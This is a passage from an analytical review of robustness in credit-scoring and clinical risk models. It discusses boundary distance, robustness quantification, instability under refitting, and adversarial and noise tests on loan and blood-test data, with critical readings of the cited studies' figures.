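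If the old model was right and the true log-odds at the applicant's data have changed by less than the size of the score margin, |f(x)|, the old decision is still correct. A large distance from the boundary does not guarantee this. If a model's log-odds level off at 0.5 above the cut-off, an applicant can be arbitrarily far from the boundary, and a fall of 0.75 in the true log-odds will still make her approval wrong.

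Training a model to withstand input changes doesn't reliably help either. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a simple case with two features, one that always indicates the right class and one that agrees with it in most training cases. They fit a linear classifier, shift the training data in the direction that hurts it most, and fit a second classifier to the shifted data. They then test both on data where the unreliable feature doesn't help predict the class. With strongly biased training data and a limit on how much any one feature could change, the second classifier did better than the first if the reliable feature was easier to learn from. If the unreliable feature was easier, the second classifier relied on it even more than the first did. Their data are synthetic, but the result suggests that a larger boundary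 distance shouldn't be treated as protection against a new population.

### How much change could a prediction withstand?

An institution usually can't tell how much its new population differs from the old one until it has seen new outcomes. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, avoid this problem by asking how much the population could differ before the prediction changed. They call this amount the prediction's robustness.

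Their method is for generative classifiers, which model the probability of each combination of data and outcome. The example they use is naive Bayes, which treats features as independent among people with the same outcome. Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants repay. A steady job is found among 70% of those who repay and 40% of those who default, and the figures for savings are 60% and 30%. For an applicant with both, the model compares

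- repayment: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336
- default: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024

and predicts repayment with a probability of 0.336/0.360 = 0.93.

Detavernier and De Bock now replace a share ε of the model's distribution with any other distribution. The robustness of the prediction is the smallest ε at which some replacement changes it. In the worst case, the replacement consists entirely of defaulters with the applicant's data, so the prediction changes when

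(1 − ε) × 0.336 = (1 − ε) × 0.024 + ε.

This gives ε = 0.24 and is called the global measure. The local measure instead contaminates each of the model's component distributions by the same share, keeping the naive Bayes structure. With t = ε/(1 − ε), the prediction changes when

(0.2 + t)(0.4 + t)(0.3 + t) = 0.336.

The solution is t = 0.4, or ε = 0.29.

These numbers provide information that the predicted probability does not. The global measure depends on how common the applicant's data are. If only 1% of applicants had her combination of entries, instead of 36%, her global robustness would be less than 0.01, even with the same predicted probability of 0.93. It is sensible to trust predictions for rare combinations somewhat less, since the model has seen few of them. But with many features, almost every combination is rare, so the measure may mostly reflect rarity.

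Detavernier and De Bock generated data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 cases from a distribution in which up to 40% of the mixture was random. They ranked 1,000 test cases from the original distribution by each measure and measured accuracy among the cases ranked most reliable. As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, rankings by uncertainty measures, including the plain probability, deteriorated more than rankings by robustness. The robustness measures also varied less from one training set to the next.

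### Robustness and probability on credit and medical data

Because synthetic data are an easy test for a new method, Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, repeat the comparison on 14 public datasets, including German and Australian credit data. For each measure, they remove cases step by step, starting with those that have the lowest reliability scores, and average the accuracy on the cases that remain. In a harder setting, they train on only 50 cases and give each feature value in the training data a 20% chance of being replaced with a wrong one.

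The table compares the plain probability with local robustness by this average accuracy, in per cent, for naive Bayes on the credit and medical datasets I consider closest to the subject.

| Data | Probability, ordinary training | Robustness, ordinary training | Probability, harder setting | Robustness, harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 92.3 | 88.2 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| German credit | 87.1 | 87.8 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
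| Heart disease | 86.8 | 85.6 | 75.1 | 76.9 |
| Heart scans (SPECT) | 94.6 | 89.2 | 93.9 | 91.3 |
| Breast cancer | 99.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

With ordinary training, probability did clearly better than robustness on Australian credit and the heart scans. In the harder setting, robustness did better than probability on Australian credit and heart disease, and its lead on German credit grew, but it still did worse on the heart scans. Local robustness beat every other measure on six of the 14 datasets with ordinary training and on nine in the harder setting. The global measure was best on only one dataset, in the harder setting, and did badly on some datasets with many features.

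This is decent evidence that robustness can help when training data are scarce and dirty, but weaker evidence that it helps in a recession or at a new hospital. Random corruption affects all features alike, whereas a real shift may change the meaning of only one. Detavernier and De Bock also removed all continuous features, which at a bank would include income and loan amount.

They then combined the two kinds of measure by averaging each case's ranks under both, with weights chosen on the training data. For naive Bayes, combining global robustness with an uncertainty measure beat both measures used alone on eight of the 14 datasets. For generative forests, a relative of random forests, combining local robustness with an uncertainty measure did so on only two. On the other 12, the chosen weight was 0 or 1, so the combination used only one of the measures.

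### When robustness is just the odds

Most credit models, including logistic regression and boosted trees, predict only the outcome given the data. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extend robustness quantification to such models by measuring a change of population differently. They compare the odds between any two groups of cases before and after the change, and take the largest factor by which any such odds differ. They prove that a prediction withstands every change smaller than

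(probability of the likeliest class) / (probability of the second likeliest).

For the applicant at (1, 1), the odds of repayment are 0.88/0.12, or 7.4. When defaults rise from 5% to 10%, defaulters become 2 times as common and repayers 0.95 times as common, which changes the odds by a factor of 2.1. This is less than 7.4, so she is still approved. In the recession example the factor is e³, or 20, so she is no longer approved.

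With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, the measure equals e to the power of |f(x)|, so it ranks cases exactly as the score margin does and cannot detect errors any better. It does allow the margin to be read as the amount of population change that a decision can absorb. With more classes, the ranking can differ from a ranking by top probability. A case whose top class has a probability of 0.4, with six other classes at 0.1 each, has a robustness of 4, while a case whose top class has 0.5 and whose second class has 0.4 has a robustness of 1.25.

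The guarantee is conservative because a new mix of applicants also counts as a change. If one type of applicant becomes ten times as common and repays as before, the factor is at least 10, even though the correct decision for each applicant stays the same. However, the measure assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. Doubling the loan model's weights would raise the applicant's robustness from 7.4 to 55 without moving the boundary. Lassance and De Bock warn that overconfident models will look robust and recommend calibrating them first.

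A rule based on the measure can also choose between the best and second-best models for each case, switching to the second-best where its prediction is much more robust. With 5% of the training and validation labels corrupted, one version of this rule beat the single best model on 12 of 15 datasets, but never by more than 0.26 percentage points.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

Refitting can flip a decision even if the population stays the same. Suppose income (x₁) and job tenure (x₂) rise together so closely that x₁ = x₂ for every training case. The models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ then give every training case the same probability, so no accuracy test on such data can distinguish them. They also agree on an applicant at (1, 1). But an applicant at (−1, 3), with a low income and a long tenure, has a margin of 2 under the first model and −2 under the second. Both applicants are 1.41 from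 the first model's boundary, yet the second applicant's approval depends on an arbitrary choice between two models that fit the training data equally well.

Training data constrain the boundary only where there are enough cases. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) illustrate this by retraining a network on the same artificial data from different random starting weights. The boundary moved a lot in sparse regions, but predictions in dense regions hardly changed.

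A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if competing models give conflicting predictions. Hamman and colleagues trace the term to 2020 work by Marx and colleagues. In 2001, Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the broader observation that very different models can perform almost equally well. A lender can check for predictive multiplicity by training several models of similar accuracy and counting the applicants on whom they disagree. Distance to one model's boundary can't replace this count because it gives no information about where the other models' boundaries lie.

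### Old counterfactuals, new models

One practical test is whether a counterfactual still holds after the model changes. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that €10,000 more income would get her approved. She earns the money and reapplies, but the lender has since refitted its model, so she may be refused again.

Hamman and colleagues trained a network on each of several datasets, including HELOC (applications for home-equity credit) and CTG (heart traces of unborn babies). For people with an unfavourable prediction, they found the nearest counterfactuals. They then trained 50 new networks from different starting weights and checked how many of the counterfactuals still received the favourable decision. Features run from 0 to 1, and distances are Euclidean.

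| Data | Distance of nearest counterfactual | Still valid | Distance of stabilised counterfactual | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0.11 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 98.5% |
| German credit | 0.48 | 26.6% | 1.20 | 99.2% |
| CTG | 0.08 | 19.7% | 0.42 | 100% |

Far fewer than half of the nearest counterfactuals remained valid after refitting, whereas about half should have if refitting moved the boundary at random. This is likely because the search finds places where one network's boundary happens to come unusually close to the person, and other networks' boundaries are farther away there. If so, the distance to a single network's boundary partly measures chance effects of its training.

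The stabilised counterfactuals are found by starting at the nearest counterfactual and moving it until it passes a test. The test draws 1,000 random points around the counterfactual, subtracts from each point's predicted probability the gap between that probability and the counterfactual's own, and averages the results. The average is high only if the predicted probabilities around the counterfactual are high and vary little. The counterfactuals that passed were two and a half to five times as far away as the nearest ones, but nearly all of them remained valid after the model was refitted.

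Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a closely related score, assuming that, at every input, the new networks' predictions average out to the old network's. The survival rates of the nearest counterfactuals are hard to reconcile with this assumption. The old network's predictions for these counterfactuals were about 0.5, so roughly half should have stayed above the cut-off unless the new predictions were heavily skewed. The experiments therefore support the procedure better than the theorem does.

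Retraining can also invalidate counterfactuals for boosted trees. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) removed a single case from the German credit data and retrained the model with the same settings. This invalidated more than a quarter of the counterfactuals from two methods that look for the smallest change that flips the decision. When they instead used the nearest real case with the other decision as the counterfactual, 7.5% became invalid.

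In a harsher test, Dutta and colleagues trained one model on half of the training data and new models on the other half. They also tried a simple remedy, requiring a predicted probability above the 0.5 cut-off when searching for the counterfactual. These are the results for HELOC, with a search that minimises Euclidean distance. The last column is the share of counterfactuals that an outlier detector classified as typical of the data, calculated from the paper's average score.

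| Required probability | Distance | Still valid | Typical of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 33.0% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 98.8% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 100% | 40% |

Raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7 doubled the distance, and nearly all of the counterfactuals stayed valid. A modest score margin therefore protects well against this kind of refitting, although on German credit 1.5% of the counterfactuals were invalid even at a required probability of 0.99. As the requirement rises, the counterfactuals become less realistic, because the search increasingly returns combinations of data that few people have. Dutta and colleagues' own method moves each counterfactual towards a real case in a stable region, which keeps it more typical but usually puts it farther from the original case.

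These tests all use altered data deliberately placed near a boundary. Most applicants are farther away, so the figures don't show how many ordinary decisions a refit would flip. No distance protects against every possible refit. Both papers prove that someone can always construct a new model that invalidates old counterfactuals, and in Hamman and colleagues' proof, the new model need differ from the old one only around the counterfactual.

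A lender could avoid the problem by recording its promises and honouring them whatever the new model predicts. Dutta and colleagues object that this takes a lot of storage and can be unfair, because two nearly identical applicants would get different decisions if only one had received a promise. They also doubt that old counterfactuals should survive every change. After a real economic shift, the income that once made repayment likely may no longer be enough, so a lender that kept its promise might approve a loan it expects to fail.

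## What have robustness tests of credit models found?

Most robustness tests of credit models alter loan applications within a fixed limit and measure how well the model then distinguishes defaulters from borrowers who repay. These tests have repeatedly found that small changes cause models to accept many defaulters. Some of the main results depend on how the researchers produced and checked the altered applications. Few studies measure an individual applicant's distance to the decision boundary.

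### Peer-to-peer loans under attack

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer platform where private investors fund other people's loans. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, which weighs each feature in light of the others. They allowed only six features to change: income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance and utilisation of revolving credit such as credit cards, the loan's purpose and the zip code.

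One attack took a single step along the gradient, with each change limited to a tenth of the feature's range. Another took 40 smaller steps within the same limit and had almost the same effect. The third, DeepFool, had no such limit. The fourth corrupted the data at random, setting some numbers to their lowest or highest value and swapping some categories. The table shows the percentage of defaulters that each model still identified.

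| Model | Unaltered | Single step | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
| Neural network | 77.3 | 69.8 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| Transformer | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 73.9 |

The single-step attack let through another 7 to 11 of every 100 defaulters. For logistic regression, this is the true worst case for the features the attack could change.

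The DeepFool figures are harder to interpret. Without a limit on the size of the changes, one step should move almost every refused applicant across logistic regression's flat boundary, yet the model still caught 56% of defaulters. Limits on the features' values may have prevented many of the changes. The study's appendix also gives different results, 64.4% for the neural network and 60.2% for the transformer, for what appears to be the same test. The models' ranking under DeepFool is therefore unreliable.

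Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the tests on a smaller dataset from Prosper, another peer-to-peer platform. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a good borrower gets a better score than a defaulter. The neural network's AUROC fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under the single-step attack and to 0.545 under DeepFool. Random corruption lowered it only to 0.690.

On unaltered data, all three models had an AUROC of about 0.90 for Lending Club but about 0.70 for Prosper. A gap this large could mean that one of the Lending Club inputs partly reveals the outcome. Random corruption lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 on Lending Club and by less than 0.01 on Prosper, which would make sense if that input were among those corrupted.

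### Defended models that improve under attack

In the study's adversarial training, altered applications made up a fifth of the training data. The transformer trained on single-step attacks had an AUROC of 0.980 on attacked applications, higher than the ordinary transformer's 0.905 on unaltered ones. The table shows the percentage of defaulters that the adversarially trained models caught.

| Model | Unaltered | Single step |
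|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71.0 | 86.8 |
| Neural network | 68.4 | 84.7 |
| Transformer | 68.4 | 94.4 |

Attacks meant to hide defaulters made them easier to detect. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the models learned to recognise the fixed-size change. In every model, the share of good borrowers classified correctly was identical before and after the gradient attacks, so the attacks seem to have altered only defaulters' applications, which would make any sign of alteration enough to identify a defaulter. A real lender would not have this advantage, because people who go on to repay may exaggerate too.

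An attack aimed at the logistic regression model would push every altered score towards approval, so the model could not catch more defaulters than before. Yet the share of defaulters it caught rose from 71.0% to 86.8%. The altered applications must therefore have been computed against a different model, presumably the one without adversarial training. The test doesn't show how the defended model would perform against applicants who adapted to it.

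The defence also reduced the share of defaulters the transformer detected in unaltered applications from 75.9% to 68.4%, although its accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6%. Most borrowers repay, so a model can gain accuracy by approving more people.

Training on gradient attacks did not protect against random corruption. The neural network's AUROC on corrupted data was 0.852 with single-step training and 0.855 without it. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of attacks, which gave the most even results across their tests. The advice is sensible if a lender faces several kinds of error, but the figures for gradient attacks probably exaggerate the benefit.

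### Four valid flips or 2,832

An attack can also make a model look safe by producing applications that nobody could submit. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on three fraud datasets and a set of 1.3 million Lending Club loans. They sampled a tenth of the loans and used a fifth of that sample, about 26,800 loans, for testing. The attack took ten gradient steps and could change each feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations.

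It targeted a neural network, and its changes had to satisfy rules such as the instalment formula. The table compares the results of three ways of enforcing these rules, averaged over three runs.

| Treatment of the rules | Altered loans that satisfy the rules | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|
| Attack freely, then discard invalid loans | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| Recalculate the instalment after every step | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
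| Also change only features the borrower controls | 100% | 2,832.3 |

*FraudBench* found that a neural network looked almost impossible to fool when the attack ignored the rules for valid loans and invalid ones were discarded afterwards. When the attack was restricted to valid loans from the start, it changed the network's decision on about a tenth of the test loans within the same attack budget. TabularBench had already found that testing with attacks that ignore constraints can overstate robustness.

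Restricting the attack to features under the borrower's control increased the number of valid flips but hardly changed the total. The 2,071 valid flips in the middle row were 73% of about 2,830 flips in total. The restriction mainly stopped the attack from altering features in ways that broke other rules.

Restricting an attack can also make it less successful. On a dataset of online card payments, repairing the categories after every step raised the number of valid flips from 0 to 93.7, but limiting the attack to features a fraudster controls cut the number to 4.3. That model relied more on information the fraudster couldn't control.

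Some of the 2,832 loans may be unrealistic. For this dataset, Zeng and colleagues describe checks on the instalment, some inequalities and the loan-term columns. They also allow the loan's purpose to change, but a budget of 0.1 is too small to switch it from one category to another. Some loans that passed every check may therefore have a fractional value for purpose.

Zeng and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if most of the loans ranked riskiest default. It was 0.308 on unaltered loans and 0.105 under attack, whether or not the attack respected the rules. When a fifth of loans default, a random ranking scores about 0.20 and the worst possible ranking about 0.11. The attack therefore made nearly all defaulters rank as less risky than nearly all good borrowers.

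After filtering, the figure was 0.306, almost the same as without an attack. Filtering also changed which model ranked first, because so few valid attacks were left that the filtered ranking mostly reflects how well each model predicts on ordinary data. Under an attack that only queries the model, boosted trees ranked first on the loan data before filtering, and a combination of three models ranked first afterwards. On the card payment data, the neural network fell from first place to last.

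Adversarial training raised the network's score under the rule-respecting attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the ordinary network's score on unaltered loans. This network, too, may have learned to recognise altered loans, which is worth checking. Clipping values more than three standard deviations from the average didn't help, as expected, because the attack moves each value by a tenth of a standard deviation.

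### Foundation models and borrowed attacks

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested two similar pretrained networks, TabPFN 2 and TabICL, on TabularBench's loan dataset, using the benchmark's constraint-respecting attack with a budget of 0.5.

Their robust accuracy is the share of defaulters the model still catches. This ignores wrongly refused borrowers, so a model that refused everyone would score 100%. They also tested models on applications altered to fool a different model. The table gives the percentage of defaulters caught, and its last column shows the effect of applications made to fool VIME, one of the neural networks in TabularBench.

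| Model | Unaltered | Attack on the model itself | Attack made for VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 |
| Boosted trees | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| TabPFN 2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 5.6 | 14.1 |

TabPFN 2 and TabICL were about as fragile as boosted trees under direct attack. The random forest looked almost three times as robust as any of them, but applications altered to fool VIME reduced its robustness score to 6.5%. The direct attack had missed many changes that flip the forest's decisions, and Scholten's direct attacks on TabPFN had the same problem. A lender that relied on the direct test alone could choose the forest in the mistaken belief that it is more robust.

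STG, another neural network, held up better. It caught between 60% and 65% of defaulters when tested on applications made to attack the eight other models. These applications revealed no weakness that the direct attack on STG had missed, though a stronger attack might.

Raising the attack's budget from 0.5 to 1 made little difference to TabPFN 2 and TabICL on the loan data. Most decisions that this attack could flip had already flipped at 0.5, so the test can't separate applicants very close to the boundary from those only fairly close, and smaller budgets would be more informative.

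Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the network's weights unchanged and replaces the labelled cases it learns from with attacked versions. On the loan data, this raised the share of defaulters caught under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. They report 81.5% for STG after ordinary adversarial training. But STG was one of the two networks that adversarial training ruined in TabularBench, which several of the same researchers built, so the benefit evidently depends on details of the training.

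### Calibration and expected loss

A lender that uses predicted probabilities to set interest rates or reserves also needs them to stay calibrated. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a small neural network that predicts credit default, changing each feature by at most 0.05 standard deviations. This limit applied to each feature separately, so it didn't account for relationships between features.

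| Measure | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| Average calibration error | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss, in arbitrary units | 15,071 | 15,841 |

Baviskar treats the 5% rise in expected loss as the attack's economic impact. But expected loss is the sum, over all loans, of the predicted default probability times the amount at risk times the share the lender would lose. It therefore rises whenever the model predicts more defaults, even if the borrowers are the same. An applicant who hides her risk from the model lowers the calculated loss, while the lender's real loss may grow.

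The attack pushed every prediction away from the true outcome, raising it for good borrowers and lowering it for defaulters. Because good borrowers outnumber defaulters, the total can easily rise. The 5% thus measures how much the model's estimate moved. That estimate would probably have fallen if only dishonest applicants had altered their data.

Adversarial training reduced the calibration error under attack to about 0.03, but raised the AUROC under attack only from 0.658 to 0.666. It recovered about a tenth of the lost ability to rank borrowers. These results deserve little weight because the paper doesn't name its dataset or give its sample size.

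### Are the changes realistic?

Budgets that look similar can allow very different changes. The table applies three of the budgets to the incomes in Niewzwaag and colleagues' data, which have a median of $64,000 and a standard deviation of about $61,600.

| Study | Largest change per feature | Largest change in income |
|---|---|---|
| Baviskar | 0.05 standard deviations | $3,100 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.1 standard deviations | $6,200 |
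| Niewzwaag and colleagues | 0.1 of the range | $25,000 if incomes run from 0 to $250,000 |

The last figure is only an illustration, because Niewzwaag and colleagues don't give the income range after removing outliers. The highest income in the raw data was $8.7 million, and a tenth of that, $870,000, would be absurdly large. Djilani and colleagues' budget of 0.5 can't be converted into dollars either.

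A $6,200 error is plausible for someone who earns $64,000 and forgets to deduct an expense or counts a bonus twice, but it is nearly a third of a $20,000 income. A budget proportional to income would be more realistic than the same dollar amount for everyone.

None of these studies based its budget on observed misreporting. Niewzwaag and colleagues chose theirs because it weakened the models noticeably without making them collapse. That choice guarantees a visible effect, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much harm real applicants could do.

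The studies also differ in what they assume applicants can control. Niewzwaag and colleagues let applicants change their revolving balance and utilisation, whereas Zeng and colleagues rule out changes to credit-bureau records, where lenders usually get these figures. Niewzwaag and colleagues also let income and the debt-to-income ratio change independently, although a higher income lowers the ratio if debts stay the same.

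These attacks are too harsh a test of robustness to accidental errors, because they can move every changeable feature by the full budget in the most harmful direction, whereas independent errors partly cancel out. Random corruption avoids this bias, but it can replace an income with the highest or lowest in the data, which few typing errors do.

### Earlier tests of refitting and stress

In a 2023 Bank of England staff working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues changed the models instead of the applications. They trained many neural networks on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, varying the random starting point and settings such as the learning rate. They then compared the networks' predictions and how much each feature contributed to those predictions.

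They conclude that the networks made similar predictions for different reasons, while logistic regression gave stable explanations. The most important feature was the repayment status in the latest month in 34% of the well-performing networks, and the customer's sex in 9%.

The evidence that predictions were more stable than explanations is less clear. The average similarity score was 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations. But Kumar and colleagues scaled each score separately, from its least similar pair of models to its most similar pair, so the two averages can't be compared directly. Changing only the random starting point lowered the score by 8.3 points for predictions and 3.9 for explanations.

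The networks were also only 78% to 80% accurate, while predicting no defaults would have been right for 78% of customers, so some of the instability may come from networks that had learned little. The paper doesn't report how many customers would have received a different decision, which a lender would need to know before refitting its model.

Bueff, Cytryński and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning interpretability for a stress scenario generation in credit scoring*, compared logistic regression with boosted trees under a changed default rate. They used 61,239 British personal loans from 2014 and 2015, supplied by the building society Nationwide. To imitate a downturn, they raised the share of defaults by changing some outcomes with a nearest-neighbour method that reuses real applicants' data. Models trained on the altered data performed worse. They caution that this isn't a true stress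 test, because data from a single year can't show how borrowers behave over an economic cycle.

### Distance for individual applicants

Bueff and colleagues also measured distance, using a genetic algorithm to search for each borrower's nearest counterfactual, with optional limits on which features could change and by how much. They found shorter distances for some of the black-box models than for logistic regression, a difference that didn't show up in accuracy or AUROC.

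These distances come from a search, so the true distances may be shorter. A short distance for boosted trees is therefore firm evidence of fragility, but a long distance for logistic regression might only mean that the search missed a closer point. For continuous features, the exact formula for logistic regression would show whether it did.

In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), Grath and colleagues treated the distance from an approved applicant to her nearest counterfactual as a safety margin, showing how much her data could worsen before the model refused her. In the original loan example, the applicant at (1, 1) would learn that €10,000 less income and four years less in her job would bring her to the cut-off.

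An approved applicant's distance to the decision boundary is more useful to her than an accuracy figure for all applicants, but it can mislead her if the search missed a smaller change that would get her refused or if the lender refits its model.

The attack studies report only aggregate results for a whole test set. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' test, logistic regression caught 75.8% of defaulters before the single-step attack and 65.0% after it. About 11% of defaulters were therefore refused at first but approved after a change within the attack's budget. This figure is one point on a robustness distribution. It doesn't identify those applicants or show whether the other refused defaulters were just outside the budget or far beyond it.

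AUROC is even less informative about individual decisions, because it depends only on how the model ranks applicants. If everyone's log-odds of repayment rose by 1, the AUROC would stay the same, but every refused applicant less than 1 below the cut-off would be approved. The AUROC can also fall without any decision changing, if applicants swap ranks only with others on the same side of the cut-off.

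Niewzwaag and colleagues could have reported distances with little extra work by giving the sizes of DeepFool's successful changes in dollars and percentage points. Those sizes would have shown how many refusals depended on a plausible misstatement.

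## What have robustness tests of clinical models found?

Robustness tests of clinical models deal with unintentional problems more often than tests of credit models, which mostly imitate applicants who misstate their data. These problems include a small training set, blood values that vary from day to day, and hospitals that measure things differently. The clinical tests show that such problems can change a patient's predicted risk a lot, but most report only the model's performance on a whole group of patients, so readers have to work out how many decisions changed.

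### What researchers have tested

Balendran and colleagues searched for studies published up to March 2023 for a scoping review. They kept 274 publications, which yielded 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and concept of robustness. The eight concepts are altered inputs, missing data, wrong training labels, imbalanced data (where one outcome is rare), the choice of features, the choice and training of the model, new populations or settings, and adversarial attacks. Altered inputs were the most common, with 142 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least common, with 15 (3%).

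The eight categories classify changes by their source, and boundary distance is not among them. The review's main text never mentions distance to a decision boundary. Its supplement lists the metrics that studies used.

Only 82 of the combinations (16%) concerned clinical data, compared with 167 (32%) for images. All the studies of adversarial attacks used deep learning. Just one attacked clinical notes, by swapping medical terms, replacing words and deleting adverbs. Balendran and colleagues consider such attacks a matter for developers, because the attacks don't occur in real clinical settings. That may be too confident where payments depend on a patient's record.

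They searched for the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and acknowledge that searching for "stability" might have found different studies. Statisticians who develop clinical risk models often use the word "stability".

### Would other training patients have changed the prediction?

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, ask how different a model would have been if its developers had recruited a different sample of patients from the same population. They distinguish four levels of stability: the average predicted risk, the spread of predicted risks, the predictions for a subgroup and the prediction for an individual.

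One simulation used 1,000 models, each fitted to a new sample of 100 people. Only one of the eleven features affected the outcome. The models were fitted with the lasso, a form of logistic regression that shrinks weights and sets some to zero. The true average risk was 50%, and 95% of the models had an average prediction between about 42% and 58%. But for one person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 people in each sample, the average prediction stayed between 49% and 51%, but individual predictions could still be off by about 10 percentage points.

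Real developers have only one dataset, so Riley and Collins recommend the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the old one:

1. Predict every patient's risk with the original model.
2. Draw patients at random from the original data, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the old one.
3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original process, including any selection of features.
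4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Do this at least 200 times and compare each patient's predictions.

They applied the procedure to data on 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. With all patients and seven features, refitting a logistic regression changed predicted risks by only 0.3 percentage points on average. The table gives the results for smaller random subsets.

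| Patients (deaths) | Model | Average movement, percentage points | Example of a patient's original risk | Range after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (21) | logistic regression, 7 features | 3.0 | 50% | 10% to 80% |
| 752 (53) | lasso, 7 features | 1.9 | 40% | 20% to 60% |
| 752 (53) | lasso, 7 real and 20 irrelevant features | 2.9 | 30% | 10% to 60% |
| 752 (53) | random forest, default settings | 4.7 | 10% | 0% to 50% |

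A model with seven features needs at least 752 patients by Riley and Collins's formulas. Even with that many, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% could have received a prediction anywhere from 20% to 60%. The random forest's instability came largely from its settings. When Riley and Collins limited its trees to a depth of three, the average movement in its predictions fell from 4.7 to 1.9 points, the same as for the lasso.

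The classification instability index is the share of refitted models that put a patient on the other side of the cut-off from the original model. It is a flip probability in which the model varies instead of the patient's data. Ideally, it would be near zero for everyone except patients close to the cut-off, but in small samples it can be large even for patients far from it.

Their example allows a rough calculation. Suppose the cut-off is 30% and the log-odds of the patient with a 40% risk vary normally between refits. A standard deviation of 0.46 roughly matches the range of 20% to 60%. Her score margin is 0.44 in log-odds, so about 17% of refitted models would reverse the decision about her.

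The bootstrap leaves each patient's own data unchanged. In the heart attack data, low blood pressure is a yes/no feature, so one wrong reading near the cutoff can add its entire weight to the score or remove it. More training data reduces the instability from refitting but can't prevent this. If errors in her data moved the score by a standard deviation of 0.3, they alone would flip her decision 7% of the time. Errors and refitting together would flip it 21% of the time, assuming the two are independent.

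### Blood values that vary from day to day

Laboratory medicine has measured error sizes, which credit scoring lacks. Analytical variation is the slight difference between results when a laboratory tests the same blood sample twice. Biological variation is the body's fluctuation around a person's usual level. Laboratories express both as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the person's average. If the two are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, so 3% analytical and 4% biological variation make 5% overall.

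To estimate analytical and biological variation, researchers take several samples from the same people over time and measure each sample at least twice. Differences between repeat measurements of the same sample are analytical, and the rest of the variation is biological. A robustness test needs only the analytical variation if the question is whether the recorded value matches what was in the sample, but it needs both if the question is whether a blood test next week would lead to the same decision.

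In *Everything is Varied*, Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022) trained seven types of model to diagnose COVID-19, using the routine blood results of 1,422 emergency patients at a Milan hospital. They then added normally distributed noise to the test patients' values, independently for each feature. They based the noise on published figures for variation in healthy people and on repeated measurements of COVID-19 patients.

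The best AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.69 after the noise was added, and the best accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Campagner and colleagues don't report flip rates, but each percentage point of lost accuracy requires at least 1% of decisions to flip. The support vector machine lost the least accuracy, an average of 25 points, so the noise must have flipped at least a quarter of each model's decisions on average.

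The original AUROC of 0.87 is a better guide than the noise-test result to how the models would perform on new patients from the same hospital, because the recorded values in both the training and test data already contained one round of natural variation and the experiment added a second. The noise test indicates whether a decision would stay the same if the measurements were repeated.

Even for that purpose, the noise may be the wrong size. The paper's formula sets the variance of each value, instead of its standard deviation, equal to the value times its coefficient of variation. For a cell count of 0.04 with a variation of 25%, the standard deviation should be 0.01, but the formula gives a variance of 0.01 and so a standard deviation of 0.1, more than twice the count. If the laboratory recorded the same count as 40 in smaller units, the standard deviation should be 10, but the formula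 would give 3.2. If the software follows the printed formula, some features received far too much noise and others too little. Campagner and colleagues found that the noise left the overall distributions of four important blood values almost unchanged, but this doesn't rule out excessive noise in the others.

A boosted-tree model trained with 100 added noisy copies of each training patient reached an AUROC of 0.86 on noisy test data. Some of the recovery may be artificial, because the size of the noise depended on whether the patient really had COVID-19. A model trained on such data could learn to associate unusually scattered values with one diagnosis, much as some credit models seem to have learned to recognise altered applications.

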